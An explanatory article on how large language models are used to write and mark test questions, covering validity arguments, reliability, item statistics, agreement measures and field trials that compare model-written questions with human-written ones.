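# Large language models in educational assessment: writing questions, marking answers and keeping scores valid

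## What does a test score claim, and where do language models enter?

Educational assessment is the practice of judging what people know and can do from samples of their work, such as answers to test questions, essays and coursework. Teachers use the results to plan lessons. Schools, universities and licensing bodies use them to decide who moves up a year, who gets a place and who may practise a profession. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, large language models, the programs behind such chatbots, have entered this practice in three ways. Test makers use them to draft questions, schools and testing companies use them to mark essays and short answers, and candidates use them, with or without permission, to produce the work they submit.

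How much this matters depends on what people conclude from the scores. If a model drafts a faulty question for a classroom quiz, the teacher notices and moves on, but someone can lose a university place because of the same fault in an entrance exam. Testing specialists use the concept of validity to judge such conclusions, and most disputes about language models in assessment are about validity.

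### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of test scores. In this technical sense, a test is not valid in itself. A score on a school history exam may be good evidence that a student learned the year's syllabus, but it is weaker evidence that she will do well in a history degree, and even weaker evidence that her teacher is competent. Each of those conclusions needs separate support, even though the score is the same.

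Validity also comes in degrees. In a 2025 webinar on generative AI, Phillip Dawson, who studies assessment at Deakin University in Australia, told university teachers that validity is not absolute and that nobody can prove it (Reinhold, 2025, *Are we zombies?*). Assessors gather separate points of evidence and judge what a student can do.

The testing profession's main code of practice is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The current edition dates from 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. According to *Testing Standards*, NCME's overview of that edition, the problems its drafters identified already included a tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate applications such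 as automated essay scoring.

A revision is well advanced, but as of December 2026 it has not replaced the 2014 text, so anyone who defends or contests a score given by a large language model still works from a code that predates these models. The sponsors announced the drafting committee in June 2024, in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). In April 2026 the committee began presenting its proposals to members at the AERA and NCME meetings. The programme of NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a session on the foundations chapters. A second joint session covered major changes to the chapters on operations, including test development and scoring, and a third covered educational testing. NCME's *President's Message* (2026) for June gave early autumn as the time for public comment on the draft. By August NCME had also set up a task force on responsible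 AI, whose planned products include checklists and worked examples for practitioners, according to that month's *President's Message* (2026).

### From an essay to a university place

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, observed that the literature gave testers much more guidance on how to collect validity evidence than on which kinds a particular case required. He proposed choosing the evidence according to the details of how the scores are interpreted. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) sets out the mature version of this approach at length. The tester first writes down every inference that leads from a candidate's performance to the eventual decision, and then checks whether each one holds.

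Suppose a university requires its history applicants to write one essay on why the Weimar Republic collapsed. They have 45 minutes and write in a supervised hall. A marker gives each essay 0 (weak), 1 (adequate) or 2 (strong), and the university admits those who receive a 2. One applicant writes four pages, receives a 2 and is admitted. The university's decision to admit her based on this essay relies on four inferences.

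The *scoring* inference runs from the performance to the score. It is sound only if the rubric, the written marking criteria, rewards historical argument and the marker applied it without being swayed by neat handwriting or a familiar surname. Evidence on this comes from comparisons between markers and studies of what markers attend to as they read.

*Generalisation* is the inference from that one score to the score the applicant could expect on similar tasks. The university wants to treat the 2 as typical of her, whatever the topic, the day or the marker, but one essay is weak evidence for that. She may have revised the Weimar Republic the night before. To test the inference, researchers have the same people write several essays for several markers and see how much the scores vary. If they vary too much, the usual remedy is to add tasks or markers, which costs money.

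*Extrapolation* is the inference from expected performance on such tasks to ability outside the test. A history student reads for weeks, weighs documents that contradict each other and rewrites drafts, none of which fits into 45 minutes. The university therefore needs reason to think that people who write good timed essays also do these things well. It could compare admitted students' entry scores with their later marks, or analyse whether the exam requires the same kind of reasoning as the degree.

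The university must then justify its *decision* about where to set the cutoff for entry and what happens to applicants below it, even if the test measures historical ability perfectly. Suppose it sends applicants who score 1 to a preparatory year. To justify that policy, it would have to show that these students do better after the extra year than they would have done without it, which a correlation between entry scores and degree results would not show.

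Each inference depends on the one before it, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for weak evidence for another. A study in which two markers agreed on ten thousand essays would strongly support the scoring inference, but the university would still not know whether timed essays predict good dissertations.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to using one concept of validity for the whole chain of inferences. He argues that the word has come to cover two incompatible concerns, support for what a score means and support for how people use it, and that the confusion has held back both theory and practice. He would keep the term for meaning and defend uses by other methods. His argument has some merit, since the decision inference involves trade-offs and values that no analysis of essays can settle. But his proposal mostly changes the labels, because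 anyone who admits students based on a score must still defend both the score's meaning and the admission policy.

### How a consistent score can still mislead

A test's construct is the knowledge or skill its makers intend to measure. In the example, the construct might be the ability to build a historical explanation from evidence. Scores can fail to reflect the construct in two ways.

Construct-irrelevant variance consists of differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. Slow typists lose marks on a typed exam, for instance, and some markers are generous to long essays. What counts as irrelevant depends on how the construct is defined. Spelling is part of written English but irrelevant to historical reasoning. Test designers have to decide what counts before anyone can say whether a marker, human or machine, is scoring the wrong thing.

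Construct underrepresentation is the failure to cover important parts of the construct. The Weimar essay barely tests the criticism of sources, so a student who excels at it and one who is poor at it could both earn a 2, however carefully the essays are marked.

Reliability is a different property, the consistency of scores across markers, questions or occasions. Classical test theory treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and a random error E, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

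reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

A reliability of 0.84 means that 16% of the variance in scores is error. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error in one person's score is 10 × √(1 − 0.84), or 4 points. Low reliability limits validity because, in the classical model, the correlation between a score and any other measure cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability.

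High reliability does not guarantee that a score measures what it is meant to measure, because the "true" score in this theory, T, is only the average a person would get over many repetitions of the same procedure. A program that marked essays by counting their words would give the same essay the same mark every time, so E would be zero and its reliability across repeated markings would be perfect, but T would reflect only word count. Any irrelevant but steady influence becomes part of the true score, and no reliability coefficient can detect it there.

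Debelak and Ziegler (2026) report a real but milder case in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*. They evaluated the scores of DistilBERT, a small language model, on a collection of essays from the Hewlett Foundation. Internal consistency, the agreement among parts of the same assessment, ranged from 0.77 to 0.92, which they judged sufficiently high. They also found evidence that the scores were valid, but they found signs of unfairness when they compared human and machine scores across essay topics. DistilBERT is far weaker than current models, so these figures may not carry over. Even so, a high consistency coefficient would not rule out unfairness in a newer model's scores.

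### Statistics for single questions

In testing, an item is one question or task together with its answer options or marking guide. Before an item counts towards anyone's score, testers usually try it on real candidates in a field test and compute a few statistics.

In classical statistics, item difficulty is the proportion p of candidates who answer an item correctly. If 150 of 200 candidates get an item right, p = 0.75. The name misleads newcomers because a higher value means an easier item.

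Discrimination is how well the item separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. The usual index is the point-biserial correlation between success on the item (1 or 0) and the total test score:

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ is the mean total score of the candidates who got the item right, M₀ is the mean for those who got it wrong, and s is the standard deviation of all the totals. If the 150 candidates who got it right average 32 points, the other 50 average 26, and s is 8, then r = (6/8) × √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.32, which is fairly good. Test developers commonly review items below about 0.2. A negative value means that weaker candidates did better on the item than stronger ones, and the first thing to check for is an error in the answer key.

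Both statistics depend on who sat the trial. The same item will have a higher p in a selective school than in a struggling one. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by placing candidates and items on one scale. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a candidate of ability θ answers correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The scale for θ usually has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The parameter b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a candidate has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Unlike with p, a higher b means a harder item. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability rises around b.

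If an item has a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, a candidate at θ = 0.5 has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One standard deviation higher, at θ = 1.5, the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%, and one standard deviation lower, at θ = −0.5, it is 23%. If a were 0.4, those last two figures would be 60% and 40%, so a right answer would be much weaker evidence of ability. Once testers know a and b for a bank of items, they can build exam papers of equal difficulty from different questions, or give each candidate questions near her level. Estimating the parameters well normally takes responses from hundreds of people, which makes field tests slow and expensive.

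An item may also be harder for one group than for another of equal ability, which is called differential item functioning (DIF). Ability has to be equal because a group that has had worse teaching may get an item right less often without any fault in the item. Analysts therefore compare candidates who match on ability, using total scores or θ. Suppose a history item contains an idiom that second-language speakers seldom know, and its difficulty b is 0 for first-language speakers and 0.5 for second-language speakers, with a = 1.2 for both. At θ = 0, first-language speakers have a 50% chance of success and second-language speakers 35%. A DIF statistic can detect this gap but not its cause, so reviewers have to read the item and judge whether the extra difficulty belongs to the construct.

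### Agreement between two markers

Essays have no answer key, and so the evidence for the scoring inference usually includes a comparison of marks from two markers. The simplest figure, the percentage of identical marks, has two faults. Markers who both favour the middle of the scale will often coincide by luck, and a disagreement of one mark counts the same as a disagreement of five. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for both:

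QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that received mark i from one marker and mark j from the other. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each marker kept their own overall distribution of marks but assigned the marks to essays at random. The weight w grows with the square of the difference between the two marks, and k is the number of points on the scale. QWK is 1 when the markers agree on every essay, 0 when agreement is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse than chance.

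Here are two markers' scores for ten of the Weimar essays, on the scale from 0 to 2.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Marker B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

On a three-point scale, a one-mark disagreement has weight 0.25 and a two-mark disagreement has weight 1. The markers differ by one mark on essays 3 and 7 and by two marks on essay 10, so the observed sum is 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 1 = 1.5.

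Each marker gave three 0s, four 1s and three 2s. For the chance sum, the expected count in any combination is the product of the two markers' totals for those marks, divided by ten. The four combinations that are one mark apart (0 with 1, 1 with 0, 1 with 2, 2 with 1) have an expected count of 4 × 3 / 10 = 1.2 each, or 4.8 together. The two combinations that are two marks apart have 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9 each, or 1.8 together. The chance sum is 4.8 × 0.25 + 1.8 × 1 = 3.0, so QWK = 1 − 1.5/3.0 = 0.50.

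Changing marker B's scores in the table shows how QWK behaves. If B had given essay 10 a 1 instead of a 0, the two markers would still agree exactly on seven of the ten essays, but QWK would rise to 0.73. If B had instead given every essay a 1, B would match A exactly on four essays and come within one mark on all ten. A vendor could report this as "100% exact or adjacent agreement", even though QWK would be 0.

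QWK also depends on how widely the marks spread. If two markers each give a 1 to nine essays and a 2 to the tenth, but pick different essays for the 2, they agree on eight of the ten essays, yet QWK is −0.11. A value from a group of very similar candidates is therefore not comparable with one from a mixed group. A high value also does not show that either marker is right, since two markers who both favour long essays will agree very well.

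### Where language models join the chain

A large language model is a neural network, a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train on a huge body of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Further training makes the output follow instructions. To produce a reply, the software computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on every word of the prompt, so two instructions that a teacher would consider equivalent can produce different replies. The draw is usually random, so the same prompt can also produce different replies. Operators can set the software to always choose the most likely token, but small rounding differences between runs may still change the reply. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.55 and 0.35 to the marks 0, 1 and 2 for an essay,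 the most likely mark is 1. With random draws, however, 45% of runs will return a different mark, and two independent runs will agree only about 44% of the time. Each run can include a fluent justification, but the training that makes the prose fluent does not guarantee that the mark is right.

Testing organisations choose two of the three uses, writing questions and marking answers. NCME's *President's Message* (2026) for November names scoring and item generation among the areas where AI is expanding what is possible, and reports that proposals for the council's conference on AI in measurement nearly doubled in a year. Candidates introduce the third use, whether or not the testing organisation planned for it.

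Using a language model to write questions puts generalisation at risk first, because the questions on a paper stand in for all those the tester might have set. If a request for fifty items on Weimar Germany yields thirty variations on the hyperinflation of 1923, a high score supports conclusions about hyperinflation and little else. Extrapolation is also weakened if the questions reward recall when the degree requires argument, which is another case of construct underrepresentation. A wrong answer key directly undermines the scoring inference.

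A language model that marks answers directly affects the scoring inference, as did older scoring programs, which mostly combined text features that engineers had selected. With a language model, two kinds of error need separate checks. Variation between runs or between wordings of the instructions behaves like random error. It lowers reliability, and a tester can measure it by marking the same essays repeatedly and reduce it by averaging the scores. Repeated marking and averaging will not reveal or remove a consistent preference for, say, polished phrasing.

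The candidate's helper threatens extrapolation, and the usual checks can easily miss the problem. Suppose the Weimar essay were homework and the applicant had a chatbot write it. The essay may well deserve its 2, so the scoring inference holds. With the same chatbot she would probably earn a 2 on the Russian Revolution as well, so generalisation holds too, perhaps better than it would for her own work. But extrapolation fails because those scores don't show what she can do in a seminar without the chatbot, unless the university has decided that working with such tools is part of what it wants to measure. Item statistics have the same problem. If p for a take-home question climbs from 0.55 to 0.80 in two years, the students may have learned more or found a better helper, and the university cannot tell which from p alone.

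## How does a language model draft a test question?

Test makers were trying to automate question writing long before ChatGPT, mainly because writing questions by hand is expensive. *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items* (Gierl and Lai, 2013) cites an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 for each usable question. It also cites an estimate that a 40-question adaptive test, which chooses each candidate's next question based on earlier answers, needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions if it runs twice a year. A bank of 2,000 would cost $3 million to $5 million, and the test maker would have to keep adding questions as candidates see the existing ones.

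Drafting is only part of the cost of a new test question, however. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) gives costs for the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the US government's survey of school achievement. Writing and reviewing an item with answer options costs $1,000 to $2,500, and piloting it on students costs another $25,000 to $35,000. About half of new items fail at the pilot. NAEP is unusually expensive, and the pilot figure probably includes some fixed costs, but most of the cost would remain even if a machine drafted the items for free.

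### Templates came first

The older method is template-based automatic item generation. Specialists take a good question, replace some of its details with slots, and list what may go in each slot. Software then fills the slots. Gierl and Lai show this with a surgical question from a medical licensing exam. Lightly reworded, their template reads:

*A [age]-year-old [man/woman] has a mass [pain] in [location], which appeared [onset]. The mass is [findings], and blood tests show [white cell count]. What is the best next step?*

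The four answer options are always exploratory surgery, reduction of the mass (pushing it back in), hernia repair, and ice. Here are two of the variants.

| Slot | Possible values | Variant 11 | Variant 137 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25 to 60, in steps of 5 | 35 | 25 |
| Sex | man, woman | woman | woman |
| Location | left groin, right groin, navel, near a recent operation | left groin | left groin |
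| Pain | none, mild, severe, intense | none | severe |
| Onset | hours, days or months ago; days ago after moving a piano | a few months ago | a few days ago |
| Findings | protruding but painless; tender; tender and red; tender and reducible | protruding but painless | tender and red |
| White cell count | normal, elevated | normal | elevated |
| Keyed answer | one of the four options | ice | hernia repair |

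The software cannot combine the values freely, because a painless mass with signs of infection would make no clinical sense. Two experienced physicians therefore described four types of hernia, and each type determines the pain, onset, findings, blood result and answer. The software combined the four types with eight ages, two sexes and four locations to produce 256 items. If the physicians had marked the wrong answer as correct for one type, 64 items would have been wrong, although a reviewer who noticed could have corrected them all at once.

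Items generated from a template look alike, and test developers call them "clones" or "Franken-items". Gierl and Lai measured the resemblance with an index that is 0 when two items share no words and 1 when they use exactly the same words. Their variants averaged 0.74. A more elaborate template, which also varied the wording of the sentences, produced 16,384 items that averaged 0.53.

Building a template takes so much work that it is worthwhile only if the template produces many questions. The National Academies cite a 2019 analysis by Kosh and colleagues, who put the break-even point at 173 to 247 items within one narrow content area. An admissions test that is given often might need that many, but NAEP needs only a few per area.

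A language model largely removes this threshold, because a test maker can reuse one set of instructions for topics as different as hernias and the Weimar Republic. But it also removes the physicians' rules, which, when correct, guarantee that a template's answer fits the case. Someone therefore has to check each item the model writes.

### From specification to draft

Recent systems split the work into steps, each with its own instructions. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes English questions for US schools. It starts from a *specification* of the school grade, curriculum standard, question format and intended difficulty. The instructions also define difficulty for each grade. For example, a hard question for the oldest students must require them to combine several interpretations of a text. Without such a definition, a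 model can make a question harder just by using obscure words. Another common failure at this step is a question that tests only shallow recall, because a model asked for "a question on hyperinflation" can meet the request by asking for a date.

The *source text* ties the question to what candidates have studied. Isley, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini model the syllabus, course description and past homework or exams from each college course they studied. One question for a biochemistry laboratory course asked which mistake would get a student's report returned ungraded. The answer was in the material, but it was a course rule unrelated to biochemistry. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, a review of automated checking, say that a question drafted from a lecture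 transcript may depend on a diagram shown only in the video.

The *prompt* usually includes examples. Isley and colleagues started with five questions from a published Advanced Placement statistics exam, regardless of the course, and then added up to five accepted and five rejected questions from the model's own output. Chen and colleagues showed the model three accepted and three rejected items, with a diagnosis of each rejected one. Examples can convey a standard that is hard to put into words, but they also make near-copies more likely, so Isley and colleagues' checking step compared each new question with the accepted ones.

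Next the model writes the *correct answer and the distractors* (the wrong options). Distractors are the hard part, because a wrong option that no student would choose only makes guessing easier. Chen and colleagues have the model list three or four misconceptions before it drafts anything, then justify each distractor by completing a sentence about what a student who chose it probably thinks, and why. They also require all options to be within 20% of one another in length, because writers tend to add qualifications to the correct answer to make sure it is right, and candidates learn to pick the longest option. Moore and Diana report that experts who reviewed 271 multiple-choice questions in five subjects most often found this flaw, a correct answer longer than the other options, which appeared in 59 questions.

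Fill-in-the-blank questions are harder for a model to generate than multiple-choice ones because the answer key must list every word a marker should accept. A multiple-choice answer only has to be the best of four options the model wrote. In Chen and colleagues' work, rules against accepting too many words made the model leave out good ones, and rules against omissions made it accept too many.

### Checking the draft

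Most systems then have a model *criticise and revise* the draft. Chen and colleagues do this in the same conversation, instructing the model to act as a hostile reviewer and run a list of specific checks, such as putting every accepted word into the blank to see whether the meaning changes. *ActuBench* (2026), a project on actuarial exam questions, uses a separate model that has not seen the drafting, because a model checking its own question is likely to miss its own errors. Isley and colleagues repeated drafting and judging until they had 20 acceptable questions. In a final round, they discarded any whose stated answer the judging model judged wrong, and kept the hardest ten. But the same o3-mini model drafted and judged the questions, so an error it made consistently could have survived.

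High pass rates from such systems should be interpreted with care. In Chen and colleagues' final run, an automated evaluator approved 97.8% of 9,074 items. When they had three models from other companies judge a sample again, the models agreed only weakly with the original verdicts (a kappa of about 0.13, where 0 is chance) and no better with one another. The 97.8% therefore reflects one evaluator's standard. No students had answered the questions.

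*Automatic filters* look for particular faults and are best at finding visible ones. Moore and Diana describe a program called SAQUET that checks each question for 19 flaws, partly by fixed rules and partly with a language model. Across the 271 questions, it made 5,149 yes-or-no decisions and got 94.1% right, but experts had found only 356 flaws, so a program that never reported one would have scored 93.1%. SAQUET was good at spotting a correct answer that was longer than the other options. It was weaker at spotting questions with more than one correct answer. Its F1 score for that flaw, which falls with both missed flaws and false alarms, was at most 0.46 out of 1 in every subject.

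Wrong keys are hard to catch for the same reason. In one dental study in Moore and Diana's review, GPT-4 found all seven duplicate questions but only one of six with a wrong or missing answer. Another study's method flagged a question for review whenever two models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. It caught 35% of the defective questions and wrongly flagged about 7% of the sound ones. Today's stronger models should do better on factual questions, but a test maker would need to measure the improvement separately for each type of flaw.

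Test makers need a separate search to find generated questions that nearly copy published ones. A word-overlap index like Gierl and Lai's will find a question that repeats another's wording, and testers have used it to look for stolen questions. It can miss a published question that the model has paraphrased, so the search should also compare meaning. The search can only cover collections the test maker can access.

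*Expert review* follows these filters. According to *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), the problems that language models have added to question writing include invented facts and explanations that do not match the answer. A subject specialist is the person most likely to notice them. Specialists also need to compare the revised question with the specification. In a trial described in Moore and Diana's review, an automated system revised 20 economics questions. Experts judged 17 free of flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content. The last step is the *field test*.

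### One question, from specification to correction

Suppose the history department from the Weimar example wants a multiple-choice question. Its specification asks for four options, one best answer and a difficulty p of about 0.6. Candidates must apply what they know about who gained and lost from the hyperinflation of 1923, so recall alone should not be enough. A model might return this draft:

*Who benefited from the hyperinflation of 1923 in Germany?*

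- A. Pensioners
- B. People who owed fixed sums in marks, because they could repay their debts in money that had lost nearly all its value
- C. Industrialists who had borrowed heavily
- D. Nobody

The draft gives B as the answer and explains that the German state benefited too, by paying off its reparations in worthless marks.

Option B is far longer than the others. Option C is also correct, since those who had borrowed heavily in marks gained for the reason B gives. Option D contradicts the question, so few candidates will choose it. The question fails the specification because a student can pick B by remembering a sentence from a textbook. The explanation is also wrong, because the Allies had fixed reparations in gold marks, which kept their value.

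A first revision might describe four people and ask which of them gained. If three had lent money and one had borrowed it, a candidate who knew no history could choose the odd one out. The next version removes that cue:

*At the start of 1922, four people in Berlin had these finances. Judging by these alone, whose position had improved most by November 1923?*

- A. A teacher whose savings are in war bonds
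- B. A clerk who owes marks on his mortgage
- C. A tailor who owes dollars to a bank
- D. A widow who has lent marks to a neighbour

The answer is still B, but the options now include two borrowers and two lenders and are about equally long. Each distractor matches a possible mistake. Candidates who choose A may think that the state protected its bondholders. Those who choose C may have learned that borrowers gained but forget that a debt in dollars did not shrink with the mark. Those who choose D may confuse the lender's position with the borrower's. The question leaves out the word "hyperinflation", so candidates have to know what happened between the two dates. Only a field test can show whether p is near 0.6 and whether anyone chooses A.

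### Learning from measured items

A test maker that already has field-test results can use them to choose the examples in the prompt. Laverghetta and Licato (2023), in *Generating Better Items for Cognitive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT. Their questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each category of question, they put the three items with the highest measured discrimination into the prompt under the label "high discrimination" and the three with the lowest under "low discrimination". They then asked GPT-3 for five new high-discrimination items.

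The researchers generated 400 items this way. Four doctoral students reviewed them and approved 92, and the researchers gave 60 of those to human participants alongside the original questions. The new items had better statistics in many cases. But the analysis includes only 18 people, and in a sample that small a discrimination of 0.3 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The idea is sensible and easy to try, but this study is weak evidence that it works.

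Supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on pairs of instructions and good items until similar instructions produce similar items. In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues (2026) prepared several hundred such pairs from the national curriculum and a German medical school's lecture slides, past exam questions and staff publications. The tuned model wrote 15 exam questions within a few minutes, and they performed about as well in the exam as questions written by staff. The researchers did not measure whether the questions required reasoning or only recall. This matters because a model trained on a school's past questions will tend to reproduce their patterns, including any emphasis on recall.

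### What operating test programmes do

The Duolingo English Test, an online test that more than 5,900 academic programmes accept, uses language models to generate its items. Its technical manual, *Duolingo English Test* (Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues, 2025), outlines the procedure. Engineers write and refine separate prompts for each type of task. For the interactive reading task, Duolingo used GPT-3 to write both the passages and the answer options. A working prompt can quickly yield hundreds or thousands of items. The pool is so large that two test sessions are unlikely to share a single item, which makes memorising questions much less useful to cheats.

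Automatic filters then check every item for language errors, biased wording and unacceptable terms. Subject specialists edit the remaining items and check their facts, since a false statement in a reading passage could distract a candidate who knows better. Two or three more reviewers, whom Duolingo selects for their varied backgrounds, judge whether each item is fair. They look for specialist or culture-specific knowledge that would give some candidates an advantage unrelated to their English. An internal platform, the "item factory", distributes this work and mixes training items into each reviewer's queue to monitor how consistently they judge. After the test has run, analysts look for differential item functioning, and specialists decide whether to keep, revise or retire the items the analysts flag.

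LanguageCert, a British-based provider of English tests, uses AI to generate items while people make the final decisions, according to its chief languages officer, Marios Molfetas, in the preface to *Certifying Quality in Assessment and Learning* (2026), edited by Lampropoulou and Coniam. In the same volume, the company's chairman, Michael Milanovic, calls automatic generation a reality but still imperfect, and thinks tests with unique items for each administration could be a year or two away. But *Exploring LLM Simulations for Pre-Operational Prediction of Reading Test Item Difficulty* (Coniam, Milanovic and Lampropoulou, 2026) cites a review of 60 studies of model-written items that found little evidence on their difficulty, discrimination or reliability.

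Reviewing items one by one cannot establish whether a test as a whole measures the right skills. In *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, Cushing (2025) compared the Duolingo test with TOEFL iBT and argued that a commitment to automated generation and scoring limits how fully a test like Duolingo's can represent academic English. She found that TOEFL iBT has longer reading and listening passages and requires candidates to combine information from several texts. ETS owns TOEFL and published her report, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Still, Duolingo's reviewers could approve every item without answering her objection, which concerns construct underrepresentation (a test's failure to cover all of the ability it is meant to measure), because they judge items written for task types that the company has already chosen.

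## Do model-written questions measure as well as human-written ones?

Reviewers can check a question's facts and wording, but they need candidates' answers to measure its difficulty and discrimination. Few researchers have collected such answers for model-written questions. In most of the trials that exist, these questions separated strong candidates from weak ones about as well as human-written questions did. However, they were often too easy, and more of them failed outright when nobody edited them. Some of the comparisons are also less reassuring because the human-written questions were poor.

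### The largest trial

In spring 2025, 1,208 students in 71 US college classes took ten-question exams that Isley and colleagues had generated with o3-mini from each course's materials. Another 478 students, in 20 statistics classes, took ten questions from a 2012 practice exam for Advanced Placement (AP) Statistics, a college-level course for secondary-school pupils. Neither students nor teachers knew where the questions came from. All the students had taken the same quantitative reasoning test at the start of term, which the researchers used to place both groups on one ability scale.

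Students answered about 60% of the model's questions correctly, against 39% of the AP questions. In item response theory terms, average difficulty (b) was −0.45 for the model's questions and 0.35 for the AP questions, and average discrimination (a) was 1.3 for the model's and 1.2 for the AP. The 95% interval for the difference in discrimination ran from −0.09 to 0.25, so the two sets may discriminate equally well, and the model's questions are unlikely to have been much worse.

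Difficulty and discrimination together determine how precisely an exam measures people at a given ability θ. The "information" that one question provides is

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the probability of a correct answer at that ability. Adding up the ten questions gives the exam's information, and I / (1 + I) gives its reliability at that ability. The model-written exams peaked at an average of 3.85, a reliability of 0.79, and the AP exams at 2.61, a reliability of 0.72. The peaks were in different places. The model's exams measured best about half a standard deviation below average ability, and the AP exams about a third of a standard deviation above it.

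These figures favour the model, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers did not assign exams at random. Statistics classes received the AP questions and classes in other subjects received the model's, so any difference in the results could be due to the subject. The model had also worked from each course's syllabus and homework, while the AP questions came from a general syllabus, and o3-mini had picked the hardest ones that fitted the course. Hard multiple-choice questions discriminate less well because more of the correct answers are lucky guesses. The trial is good evidence that a lecturer can get a usable short test from a model, but weaker evidence on whether the model can replace a professional question writer.

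Isley and colleagues also describe two smaller trials in which ChatGPT's questions were about as difficult as human-written ones. ChatGPT's questions discriminated slightly less well than the human-written ones among 36 students of English language teaching, and slightly better among 207 people who answered algebra questions. With so few people, chance could explain either difference.

### Why the questions come out easy

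A dissertation by Ouazzani (2026), *Psychometric comparison of AI-assisted and traditional assessment item development*, found a similar pattern in data from a field test for Part One of the Certified Internal Auditor exam, a professional exam taken around the world. Questions written with AI assistance discriminated about as well as traditional ones but were systematically easier, even after adjustment for candidates' regions. The AI-assisted questions also had a smaller share of working distractors.

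The last two findings are probably connected. Suppose 60% of candidates know the answer to a question and the rest guess among the options they find plausible. With four plausible options, p = 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 0.70. If two distractors are so weak that nobody considers them, p = 0.60 + 0.40/2 = 0.80, although the candidates know no more than before.

An easy question can still be a good one. A test maker who has measured its difficulty can allow for it when assembling the exam or setting the pass mark, and can replace a distractor that nobody chose. Easy questions cause harm when a test maker skips the field test and assumes that new questions are as hard as the old ones.

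### Unedited questions against TIMSS

A trial in Poland compared generated questions with much stronger human-written ones, the official questions from TIMSS, an international survey of mathematics and science in schools. The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA), which runs TIMSS, supported this trial of questions for its fourth-grade test. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues had GPT-4o write 96 questions in Polish and gave them to pupils alongside 96 official ones. The analysis covers 1,201 pupils, who took the test in autumn 2024 under conditions close to those of the real survey. Half of the test booklets mixed the two kinds of question.

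The researchers removed duplicates and plainly incorrect questions, but otherwise corrected only small errors such as misspellings. They call this a "worst-case scenario" for the model. TIMSS questions, by contrast, have gone through rounds of expert editing and piloting.

The researchers flagged any question that failed one or more statistical criteria. In mathematics they flagged 23 of 48 generated questions and 18 of 47 official ones, excluding one spoiled by a technical fault. In science they flagged 32 of 48 generated questions and 19 of 48 official ones. The table combines the two subjects. A question can have several problems.

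| Problem | GPT-4o questions (96) | TIMSS questions (95) |
|---|---|---|
| Too easy (b below −2) | 14 | 4 |
| Too difficult (b above 2) | 18 | 1 |
| Negative discrimination | 4 | 0 |
| Low discrimination (a below 0.5) | 11 | 6 |
| Poor fit to the statistical model | 11 | 5 |
| A distractor that under 5% of pupils chose | 16 | 23 |
| Different difficulty for equally able boys and girls | 2 | 2 |
| At least one problem | 55 | 37 |

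Difficulty was the main weakness. GPT-4o's multiple-choice mathematics questions tended to be too easy, and its written-answer science questions tended to be too hard, including one that no pupil answered correctly. When the researchers asked for more challenging questions, GPT-4o wrote more very hard ones but also more very easy ones. Some questions made no sense. One asked for the largest number pupils could add to 84 to get a multiple of 4, although there is no upper limit.

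The official questions had more idle distractors than the generated ones, although the two sets contained almost the same number of multiple-choice questions. So human writers also often write weak distractors, and the problem in the auditors' exam does not appear everywhere.

Despite their faults, the generated questions measured nearly the same thing as the official ones. The estimated correlation between pupils' ability on the two sets was 0.88 in mathematics and 0.90 in science. But about a tenth of the model's questions were near-duplicates, and even after the researchers had removed these, two of the remaining questions both asked for the area of a rectangle measuring 8 cm by 5 cm. Pupils who got one right were more likely to get the other right than their general ability would predict. Such a pair gives less evidence of a pupil's ability than two unrelated questions would, so the test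 looks more reliable than it is.

### When "no significant difference" says little

Hölzing and colleagues studied a German anaesthesiology exam in which 157 medical students answered 15 questions from a fine-tuned model and 15 from senior staff. They found no statistically significant differences between the two sets in difficulty or discrimination. Average difficulty (p) was 0.79 for the model's questions and 0.81 for the staff's. Average discrimination (the point-biserial correlation) was 0.17 for the model's questions. For the staff's, it was 0.19 in the paper's abstract and 0.16 in its results section. The abstract and methods section also give different names for the model, GPT-4 in one and GPT-3.5-Turbo in the other.

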